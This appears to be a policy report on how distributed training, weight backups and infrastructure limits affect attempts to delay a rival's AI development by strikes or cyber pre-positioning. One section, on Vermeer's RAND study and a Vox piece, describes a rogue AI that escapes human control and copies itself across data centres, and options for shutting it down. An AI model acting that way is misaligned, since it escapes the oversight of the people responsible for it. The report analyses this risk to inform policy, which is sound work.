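Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed exchanging updates much less often. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, has four steps:

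1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own part of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, for example 500.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these changes.
4. The sites apply the average change to the shared model, and each takes a copy of the result for the next round.

For k sites, the simplest form of the update is

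θ(new) = θ(old) + α × (1/k) × Σ (θᵢ − θ(old))

where θ(old) is the shared model before the round, θᵢ is site i's copy at the end of it, and α sets how much of the average change to apply. If α is 1 and three sites move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, its new value is 0.54. If the third site drops out, the other two can average without it and get 0.53. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes into the next one.

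In the 10-billion-parameter example, the sites would now train for 2,500 seconds and then spend 160 seconds exchanging changes. The chips would be idle for about 6% of the time instead of 97%. The 160 seconds covers a single transfer, so the wait would roughly double if sites sent and received one after the other. Developers can shorten the wait further by compressing the changes, or by sending part of the model while training continues.

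The original experiments used small models, with 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers that synchronized every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training with the same compute and data. Ordinary training reached 14.72 when it made eight times as many updates in sequence, but that took eight times as long.

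Training across more sites lowers the model's quality for a given amount of compute. Epoch AI cites later results in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so the developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one, though this extrapolates far beyond eight sites. Even needing 1.5 times the compute matters to a company in a race, since a developer whose compute triples every year takes more than four months to grow by that much.

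### Runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute chips. Several small companies have tried decentralised training, partly so that people without a large data centre can take part.

| Run | Model and training | Who took part | Efficiency | Quality |
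|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s, in five countries | Chips busy 83% of the time | No equivalent centralised run |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion parameters, post-training only | Central training machines and more than 800 others producing answers | Not comparable | Better than the model it started from, by its developers' account |
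| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 participants at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200s | Chips busy about 94.5% of the time | Similar to older centralised models |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer chips | 63% of a centralised run's output per unit of compute | Slightly below a centralised run |

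Distance slowed INTELLECT-1 only moderately. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the chips were busy 96% of the time when all the sites were in the United States. A typical exchange took 103 seconds among those sites and 469 seconds among sites around the world. The loss in quality is harder to judge because, according to a forum discussion also titled *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the company trained no equivalent model at one site. In the company's earlier test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters needed 20% more compute on four sites to match one trained on a single cluster.

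*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what its developers say is the largest decentralised training run. In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model. They sent only the largest 1 in 64 of their changes, reduced each to two bits, and kept track of the rest to add to later rounds. This cut the data sent by a factor of more than 146. At least 70 participants came and went during the run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round.

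On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Developers have learned to choose better training data since Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the comparison probably makes the decentralised method look better than it is. Still, the result shows that a few dozen strangers can train a useful model over ordinary internet connections.

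Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems and the training software reinforces the more successful answers. They updated the model on trusted central machines and used volunteers' computers to generate the answers. Those computers could run a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they could keep working while the next one downloaded. They supplied about four times as much compute as the central machines, according to Epoch AI. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, they can spread more of their training across sites without slowing it down.

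### How far is this from the frontier?

A common estimate of the calculations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. That gives 6 × 10²² for INTELLECT-1 and about 5 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, about 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and frontier runs have probably grown since.

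Decentralised runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, while frontier runs grew about fivefold, so decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade. It thinks the methods could work at frontier scale, but sees no obvious way for small projects to gather enough chips. It compares these projects with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and, at its peak, had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days.

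That would be well behind the frontier, but it matters to a state considering comprehensive sabotage. Even if the state destroyed every large data centre in a rival country, people there might still be able to train fairly capable models on scattered chips, which would be harder to find. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports the related worry that governments trying to regulate AI would no longer know who had the computing power to train frontier models.

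### Linked data centres at Google and Microsoft

Large companies can avoid slow internet connections by laying their own fibre-optic cables. Transformer reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though it is unclear how many or how far apart they were. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

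Microsoft's project is much larger. The company has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, designed to work together on single large jobs, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, and Microsoft had added 120,000 miles of fibre to its AI network in the past year, TechInformed reports. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the network will connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs and cut the time for some jobs from months to weeks. This is Microsoft's description of its own product, not a measured result, but it is evidence that one of the largest AI companies expects to train across states.

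The network is also useful when no single job needs both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes moving different kinds of AI work between sites to keep the chips in use. An operator that does this every day would be better prepared to move work after losing a site, as long as the other sites had spare chips.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's study of AI's power problem describes a much larger, hypothetical network that would spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas power plants with spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites. The network could complete a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days.

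In this design, the sites exchange updates at every step instead of using DiLoCo, which is possible because the links are extremely fast. Each step would take about 5 seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre, so most of that quarter second is spent sending the data. The hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would require 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

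Spreading a training run over many sites is cheap for a company already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. Exchanging data between sites would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

Using many sites would also create difficulties that are harder to put a dollar figure on. The company would need permits in many states, and skilled workers and a reliable power supply at every site. Its engineers would have to coordinate checkpoints across the network, and each link would add a point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses until they cannot get enough power in one place.

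A threat of sabotage would add reasons both for and against using more sites. The average site in the study would have about 435 megawatts, so losing one would remove only 4% of the chips. However, the government would have to protect 23 sites and thousands of kilometres of cable. If the sites exchange data at every training step, losing one site or link could also stop all the others until engineers reorganised the run.

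### Continuing after a site fails

Google's newer version of DiLoCo addresses that problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a system in which groups of chips, called learners, never wait for each other. Each learner sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. When a failed learner returns, it can copy the current model from another learner.

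The team simulated a run on 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. With eight learners, the figure was 88%. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models had almost the same average scores on text tests. In separate comparisons without simulated failures, the method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

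The researchers used at most thousands of real chips and simulated the rest. Most of their simulated failures were brief, unlike the loss of a bombed data centre. Low-communication training can keep the surviving chips working, but it doesn't replace the lost ones. If a run on eight equal sites permanently lost one with 80 days of work left, it could continue at seven eighths of its former speed and finish in about 91 days. If it lost four, it would need 160 days.

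Training across many sites makes it easier to add replacement chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports tests in which extra learners joined partway through and shortened the training without making the model worse. Another test combined two types of TPU that ran at different speeds. After an attack, a developer could therefore add chips, including older ones, that normally serve customers, though every site would still need enough memory and a good enough connection.

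### Checkpoints and weights stored elsewhere

Checkpoints let a developer recover from ordinary faults during a training run. Copies stored at another site can also survive the destruction of the training site. The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on one large hard drive. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it includes other numbers that the training software needs to resume, but the developer can still copy it within hours over a fast connection.

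Suppose a strike destroys a site 60 days into a 90-day run. The developer has a day-old checkpoint elsewhere and can use half as many chips at another site. The remaining 31 days of work will take 62 days at half speed, so the model will be 32 days late, plus the time needed to set up the new site. Without the checkpoint, the developer would have to start the 90-day run over and would finish 150 days late. If the developer had no other chips, the checkpoint would preserve 59 days of work, but the run could not continue.

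Some kinds of training create spare copies as a by-product. In DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the model that is rarely more than a few hundred steps out of date. INTELLECT-2 sent each new version to all the machines producing answers. A company that serves customers from data centers in several countries also needs copies of the finished weights in each country.

More copies of the weights mean more places from which someone could steal them, so some developers are trying to spread training without spreading complete copies. *Agora* (2026) reports the Pluralis-8B run, which divided the model itself among the participants. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further, describing a design for training and using a model without ever assembling its full weights. This protects the participants' investment, but they give up the simplest safeguard against losing the model, a complete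 copy stored elsewhere.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor a foreign state can remove the copies people have downloaded. A government could make it illegal to possess the model, but it would have to find the copies in its own territory and persuade other governments to do the same.

Prime Intellect, an American company, built INTELLECT-2 on QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It didn't need access to Alibaba's computers, and could have started from the same model even if Alibaba had gone out of business. Prime Intellect then released its own model, code and data. Lidin and colleagues published Covenant-72B's intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model, so others can also resume training from an earlier stage.

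Open weights therefore limit what an attacker can take away. An attack on a developer with private weights could take away more, but only if the attacker also found the backups.

### What a surviving copy allows

The owner of a surviving copy can keep using the model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a few dozen chips are enough to run one copy, though serving millions of customers would take far more. The owner can also train the model further. To make a chatbot from Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues trained it on another 14.8 billion tokens, 1.3% as many as in the original run. The chatbot scored 64.7% on one test of following instructions, compared with 40.7% for Llama 2's chat version. A country that had lost most of its chips could still adapt its models in this way for new tasks, including military ones.

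Losing chips would slow the training of a larger model. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model twice as large needs about four times the compute. If the original model took 90 days to train and a strike then destroyed half the chips, training a model twice as large would take 720 days, or about two years. The developer could shorten this by finding better methods or by using the old model's answers as training data, but rivals that still had all their chips could do the same.

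## How much destruction would stop AI development: three studies

A developer that lost half its chips could gradually make up for the loss, because its country would probably keep buying chips and its researchers would keep finding ways to train models with fewer of them. A model published in 2026 accounts for both and estimates that military strikes on compute would delay AI development in the United States or China by roughly one to five years, depending mainly on when the attack comes and whether it also stops chip production.

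Two other studies cover what the strike model leaves out. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories mapped how AI development depends on electricity, water, data and skilled workers as well as chips. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, examined whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had already spread around the world.

### How the strike model works

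The strike model starts with a milestone, such as superintelligence, and an estimate of the effective compute that a developer needs to reach it. Effective compute combines the hardware with the quality of the methods:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method halves the calculations needed for a given result, a developer's effective compute doubles without a single new chip.

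The model projects physical compute by dividing a forecast of worldwide growth between countries, using Epoch AI's data on large clusters of chips. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, because the model assumes the United States will have partly closed the routes by which Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. For algorithmic efficiency, it relies on work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developers with more compute discover better methods faster.

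The model then removes some of the compute on a chosen date and calculates how much later the country reaches the milestone. Users can change how much the attack destroys, whether it also hits chip production, whether the attacker keeps striking, and whether the government gives the surviving chips to its leading developer.

### Destroying chips and stopping production

In the model, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute barely changes when it reaches superintelligence. Each year's new chips add more compute than the previous year's, so the lost chips soon become a small share of what the country would have had.

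Stopping chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacking data centres does, because most of the chips a country will use in a few years do not exist yet. But the attacker has to act early, since by the time there is clear evidence that a rival's AI is powerful enough to justify a war, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both data centres and chip production adds little to the peak delay, but it still has a large effect if done late.

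A simplified calculation shows where these results come from. It is an illustration, not output from the strike model, and it ignores improvements in methods. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Without an attack, after t years it has

C(t) = 100 × 2.5ᵗ

An attack destroys 90 units, but the country goes on building everything it had planned, so after t years it has 100 × 2.5ᵗ − 90 units. It returns to its old level of 100 when 2.5ᵗ equals 1.9, which takes about 0.7 years. It had planned to have 250 units after one year and reaches that level about four months late, so its lag behind the original path has shrunk.

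If the attack also cuts new supply by 90%, the country starts with 10 units and adds a tenth of what it had planned each year. Its stock is then

10 + 0.1 × (100 × 2.5ᵗ − 100) = 10 × 2.5ᵗ

Getting back to 100 units takes about 2.5 years. The lag no longer shrinks with time, because the country's compute stays at a tenth of the planned amount for as long as its supply does.

The table applies the same arithmetic to different dates. The first column gives the date on which, without an attack, a country would have had enough compute to reach a given capability.

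| When the country would have had the compute it needs | Delay if 90% of existing chips are lost | Delay if new supply falls by 90% | Delay if both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the attack | 8 months | None | 2.5 years |
| 3 months later | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year later | 4 months | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 years later | Under 2 months | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |

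An attacker that stops production two years ahead delays its rival by more than two years. If it waits until the rival has enough chips, stopping production achieves nothing, and the attacker has to destroy the existing chips. The delays of 2.3 and 2.5 years in the last row also require chip production to stay low for more than four years. That is possible, since a new fabrication plant takes three to five years to build, but the rival would be trying to restore supply the whole time.

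Repeated strikes cause the longest delays in the strike model. The attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then, every month, 90% of the compute the country has added. If chip production has also fallen by 90%, only 1% of the planned new compute survives. In the simplified calculation, the country would then need 4.9 years to return to 100 units.

Such a campaign would mean bombing another country every month for years. Even so, the delay in the strike model never exceeds three years if the attack begins in the last year before superintelligence. This maximum is lower than 4.9 years partly because the strike model counts better methods as well as chips. The researcher who built the model concludes that destroying compute can delay a determined rival but cannot stop it from reaching superintelligence.

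### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

A country under attack could also shift its remaining chips to AI development. In the strike model, the government can give the leading developer 90% of both the surviving compute and any built later. The developer then stops serving customers and uses all of its compute for research and training. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip production.

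Suppose the leading developer held 25 of the country's 100 units of compute before an attack that destroyed 90. If every company lost the same proportion, the developer would have 2.5 units, or 10% of its former compute. If the government instead gave it 90% of the 10 surviving units, it would have 9, or 36%. The strike model assumes that the leading developer initially uses 37% of its compute for customers, which would leave 15.75 units for research and training. If it used all 9 of its units for that work after the attack, it would have 57% of its former research and training compute.

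If the country also keeps building on schedule, the developer overtakes its original path after about three months, because 90% of a damaged national stock is soon more than 25% of an undamaged one. If new supply also falls by 90%, the developer stays behind its original path, but by 1.1 years instead of 2.5.

An attack on chip production alone could temporarily help the leading developer. In the simplified calculation, government help would give it more compute than it had originally planned, and this advantage would last about 21 months. The researcher gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the American government into pooling the country's chips.

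Pooling would probably work less well in practice. An attacker would presumably hit the largest sites first, so the surviving chips would tend to be older and spread over many small clusters. If training across eight sites loses about a third of the compute, as in the results Epoch AI cites, the 36% would be equivalent to about 24%.

A government can also use this reserve only once. If it pooled its chips before the attack, perhaps because it feared falling behind, the leading developer has nobody left to take chips from, and a 90% loss would leave it with 10% of its compute. The strike model assumes that the government pools chips after the attack, so it may overstate how much compute the developer could recover.

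### Would companies keep building?

The strike model assumes that the country spends whatever is needed to stay on its construction schedule. The researcher acknowledges that attacks would frighten private investors and their insurers, but does not settle whether the government would replace the lost money.

The length of the delay depends heavily on this assumption. If construction continued at half the planned rate after a 90% loss, the country in the simplified calculation would reach the level planned for year one about 11 months late instead of four. If construction stopped for a year and then resumed at the planned pace, it would be about 16 months late.

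Some evidence supports each side. Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres were apparently enough to put the Stargate UAE project under review, whereas Yandex went on restoring its services after it lost three sites. Neither case required a government to replace most of its country's AI investment. Anthropic's computing agreements alone are worth about $800 billion, so a government would need an enormous budget to take over such commitments from several companies. It might find the money in a war, but the attacked country could hope for little better than keeping to its peacetime schedule.

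### How much does better software depend on chips?

Better methods shorten the delay an attack causes, because the country can reach the same capability with fewer chips. How much they shorten it depends on whether researchers can keep improving those methods after losing most of their compute.

If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, on top of the 2.5-fold growth in chips, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. An attack that destroys 90% of existing chips and 90% of new supply would cause a lag of 2.5 years counting only chips, but about 1.1 years if algorithms keep improving at the old rate.

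But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the attack slowed their work so much that efficiency took two years to triple, the country would reach the effective compute planned for year one about 1.9 years late. If progress in methods stopped, the delay would be longer than for chips alone, because the plan counted on those improvements.

The strike model falls between these extremes. Extra compute speeds up research with diminishing returns, so a country that loses half its chips loses less than half its research progress. The damage grows as the loss approaches 100%. Methods that researchers discovered before the attack remain available.

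The model also assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves their successors. This is its most debatable assumption and much of the reason no attack in the final year causes a longer delay. If AI systems turn out to be less useful as researchers, algorithmic efficiency will grow more slowly, and losing chips will delay a country longer. An attacker would have to decide without knowing how useful they will be.

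*Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly supports the strike model's result with a separate argument. It argues that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training across many sites will eventually let developers go beyond the current frontier without big data centres. Bombing those data centres would then do less to stop AI development.

However, a country that can go beyond today's frontier with scattered chips may still fall far behind a rival that has large data centres and the same improved methods. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a state that wants to deny its rival a particular capability than to one that only wants to stay ahead.

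### Electricity, water, data and skilled workers

An attacker could also target something other than compute, a possibility the strike model does not consider. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a model that includes electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as well as chips. The model consists of diagrams that show which quantities raise or lower which others.

In their diagrams, growth in AI increases demand for each input. When demand exceeds capacity, the country invests in more, but the new capacity arrives after a delay that varies by input. If investment comes too late, the shortage holds back further growth. A country with plenty of chips can therefore stall because it lacks the electricity or water to run them.

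Suppose a country has enough chips for 80 units of compute and enough electricity for 100, so it can run 80. If it loses 15% of its electricity, it can still run all 80, because it has enough for 85. If it loses 15% of its chips, it can run only 68. In a country with chips for 100 units and electricity for 80, losing 15% of the electricity would cut compute to 68, while losing 15% of the chips would have no effect. The same amount of damage can therefore have very different effects, so an attacker would need to know which input was scarcest at the time.

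Clancy and Naugle expect a country's AI resources to grow along an S-shaped curve. Growth starts fast, slows as the country approaches the limits of its own resources, and lasts longer if it can draw on foreign ones. Each country tries to raise its own limits while its rival tries to lower them through bombing, cyberattacks, economic pressure or diplomacy.

If they are right about the curve, the date of an attack also matters because recovery is faster when compute is growing quickly. The strike model's result that destroying data centres makes little difference depends on such growth. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the country in the simplified calculation needs 0.7 years to return to its old level after losing 90% of its chips. If growth had slowed to 20% a year and the country kept to its building schedule, it would need 3.5 years. A mature AI industry might therefore take longer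 to recover than a booming one, unless chipmakers had spare capacity and could raise production.

If a rival lowered a country's limits far enough, some uses of AI would also be out of that country's reach. That would be closer to denial than anything in the strike model. But it would last only as long as the rival could keep the limits low, and the country would have a strong reason to find more efficient methods.

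Clancy and Naugle call their work preliminary. They have not yet turned the diagrams into a numerical simulation, so they cannot estimate how long any particular loss would delay a country. They also leave out improvements in training efficiency, which heavily affect the strike model's results. Their model is useful for finding factors the strike model may have missed, but not for estimating how much those factors would change the results.

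### The size of the attack and the value of the delay

Delaying AI development by several years would require striking several dozen sites, by the strike model's conservative count. Many sites contain several buildings that an attacker would have to hit separately. The strikes would hit the mainland of a nuclear-armed country and, if they included chip production, probably other countries too.

The count assumes that companies will keep putting most of their chips in a few very large data centres. If more of them use smaller sites and train across several data centres, an attacker will need to hit more sites for the same effect, even if the companies do so for reasons other than protection.

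The researcher considers a preventive attack by China almost infeasible. China would have to hit more sites than the United States would, further from home and with less ability to project force. Attacking American supplies would also damage China's own AI development, since Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips. An American counterattack could leave China further behind than before.

Having fewer sites to attack in China does not make an attack sensible for the United States, which already has far more compute. In the strike model, fewer early strikes do more than a larger number of late ones, so American leaders would have to start a war with a nuclear power before they had good evidence that China was close to superintelligence.

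The time gained might also be less useful than the attacker hoped. An attacker might want a few years to make AI safer or to negotiate limits on it. But the attacked country, having just learned that its rival was prepared to bomb it, would probably move its research into protected military sites and prioritize AI that could prevent another attack. The attacker might gain two years but know less about the rival's work and have less chance of reaching an agreement. The strike model's figures leave out these effects because they measure only the date.

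None of this rules out deterrence by other means. The researcher suggests the threat of cyberattacks or sanctions might be enough to deter a rival, but points out that nobody has measured how much delay those would cause either.

### Shutting down an AI system everywhere at once

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a shutdown on an even larger scale, meant to stop an AI system that has escaped human control, has spread around the world or is about to, and threatens humanity and the survival of the American government. A government facing that threat might accept damage that it would never risk just to slow a rival.

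Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, looked for technical measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out strikes on power and computing infrastructure because he judged them difficult to extend worldwide, and assessed three other measures.

| Measure | Main reasons it might fail | Damage or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings and modern equipment offer some protection, and the real effect is highly uncertain | Widespread loss of power and communications; other states might respond with nuclear weapons |
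| Shutting down the internet worldwide | The internet has many independent parts and alternative routes | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Releasing another AI system to find and disable the first | The technology is speculative and might not work against a sophisticated opponent | The second system might also escape control |

Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 150 nuclear explosions. Any nuclear-armed state would see these as the start of a nuclear attack unless it had been warned and given credible assurances. The explosions could also harm people more than the AI, because people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to respond, while the AI might recover from backups.

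A worldwide internet shutdown might slow the spread of a rogue AI, but it would be a poor way to stop AI development. A data centre could in principle continue a training run over its internal network, using data it already had. Researchers working remotely would lose access, including those in the country that ordered the shutdown.

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to more. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work. His study concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to be reliable, and that preventing the emergency is more important.

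In one respect, a running AI system is harder to stop than a state's AI development. Running a model takes so few chips that an attack could severely slow development and still leave working copies of existing models.

In other respects a state is a harder target than a rogue AI, because it can repair its data centres, defend them and strike back at whoever attacked them. Governments facing a rogue AI might also have a common interest in stopping it. Vermeer urges them to coordinate before a crisis, since acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient. A state planning to sabotage a rival cannot make such arrangements with that rival.

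## Volt Typhoon: what hidden access to a rival's infrastructure did to relations

A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI development by cyberattack, at a time it chose, would first have to get into the rival's systems in peacetime and keep its access hidden, perhaps for years. Security officials call this pre-positioning. There is no well-documented case of a state doing this to another country's AI developers. The best-documented case of pre-positioning involves American water, power, transport and communications networks, and a hacking group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. The American government says the group works for the Chinese state, which China denies.

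### What the American agencies found

Volt Typhoon began breaking into the networks of organisations on Guam and the American mainland in mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). Microsoft published a report on the group on 24 May 2023, concluding with medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

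In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI gave a more alarming account in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They confirmed that Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. Some of these organisations were on Guam, where the United States has large military bases. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, so they must have got in by early 2019, well before the start date that Bamber and Shelley give.

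The agencies judged with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. They argued that the choice of targets and the hackers' behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. Some victims were small organisations that served a larger organisation or an important location. Once inside, the hackers mostly studied the network and made sure they could return. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system, the kind of computer that operates physical equipment. But the agencies inferred this purpose from the hackers' behaviour and published no Chinese order or plan.

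### The response from 2023 to 2026

Governments first responded by publicly attributing the intrusions. On the day of Microsoft's report, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint warning that blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Release Advisory Warning of PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity*.

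In December 2023 the FBI disrupted a network of hacked routers that had helped the group hide its activity, and the bureau announced the operation the next month. The operation did not remove the hackers from the networks they had already entered. The owners of those networks had to find and remove them, and some had little security expertise.

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told a congressional committee that Chinese hackers aimed to cause panic and weaken Americans' will to resist. China's foreign ministry called the American claims extremely irresponsible and accused the United States of its own cyberattacks, according to *FBI*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. In April 2024 a ministry spokesman said Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang with no state behind it. A year later, police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three people they said worked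 for the NSA and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. Chinese state media also blamed the NSA for attacks on energy, transport, water and communications in the surrounding province, almost the same sectors that Volt Typhoon had entered.

In private, Chinese officials may have been more candid. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan when they met American officials in Geneva the previous December. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an acknowledgement and a warning. The report relied on unnamed sources, and China has not confirmed their account. If it is accurate, the warning was probably deliberate, since a Chinese diplomat would be unlikely to hint at responsibility without permission.

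The FBI's operation had a limited effect. In October 2026, researchers at Lumen, an American telecommunications company, revealed that Volt Typhoon had another hidden network, which they call Silent Train. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that the group started building it before the FBI's operation and used it more afterwards.

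Lumen first identified Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network in late 2023 and has since notified hundreds of victims, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). The hackers concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, which Lumen took as a sign that they wanted to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Lumen's lead researcher cautioned that his team had not seen all of the group's activity. Sources told DiMolfetta that the campaign had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities (*China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026).

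The intrusions reached widely and lasted for years, but no large disruption followed, so nobody knows how much the hackers could have shut down or for how long. The visible damage to relations was modest. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their governments extended a trade truce to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China responded to American chip controls by cutting off minerals that American factories needed, but the United States has announced no comparable reprisal for Volt Typhoon.

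### Spying or preparation for an attack?

An intruder who can read a power company's files may have done much of the work needed to switch off the power. American officials say that Volt Typhoon's targets are useful both for gathering intelligence and for causing physical damage (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*). The victim has to guess which the intruder intends, and a cautious government will prepare for physical damage.

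The guess about an intruder's purpose can change as evidence accumulates. Microsoft had medium confidence that the group was preparing for disruption, and nine months later the American agencies had high confidence. Bamber and Shelley report those suspicions but describe the case as a long-running espionage campaign. In August 2025 CISA and its partners warned that other Chinese groups were seeking long-term access to infrastructure networks around the world, but judged their purpose to be espionage.

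An intrusion at an AI developer would be harder to interpret than one at a water company. A small utility has few secrets, so a foreign state that stays in its network for years probably has a purpose other than theft. At an AI developer, almost everything is worth stealing, above all the model weights, so the developer could learn little about the intruder's purpose from the choice of target.

A victim may also mistake an accident for an attack. In November 2026, the United States had a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and failures at several banks within little more than a week. Many Americans feared a cyberattack, but officials found no evidence that the failures were deliberate (Skinner, 2026, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*). The government blamed the flight halt on problems during an upgrade of old equipment. Officials told Congress that there was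 "no indication" of coordinated cyberattacks (CBS News, 2026, *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*).

Those officials had time to investigate because the country was not in a confrontation with China. During a blockade of Taiwan, the same outages might have looked like the start of a war, particularly to a government that already knew Chinese hackers had been in its networks. The danger is plausible, but there is no public example of Volt Typhoon leading a government to mistake outages for an attack.

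### Does discovery push the owner to strike early?

A victim that finds hidden access can remove it. In theory this puts pressure on the owner to use the access before losing it.

The pressure to use hidden access before losing it depends on how quickly the intruder can replace it. Suppose an intruder has access to 100 networks and the defenders find a fifth of the remaining intrusions each year. If it entered no new networks, it would still have access to about 33 after five years (100 × 0.8⁵). It could keep the total at 100 by entering 20 new networks a year, which is much less dangerous than starting a war. In a crisis, however, the defenders might search every network at once and remove half the intrusions in a week. The intruder would have no time to replace them, and if it already expected a war, it would have less to lose by attacking.

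Volt Typhoon behaved like the patient intruder in this example. After its exposure in 2023, the FBI's operation and the advisory of 2024, the group carried out no known large attack and relied more on Silent Train. This is fairly good evidence that exposure in peacetime need not provoke an attack, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a Chinese commander would do if the Americans began a search during a war over Taiwan.

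Access to AI hardware would lose value even if nobody found it, because today's chips will soon be a small share of a country's compute and the intruder would have to get into the new ones too. An intruder trying to stop a particular training run would have only weeks or months to act. Intruders could therefore be more tempted to strike early against an AI developer than against a power company, though no known case has tested this.

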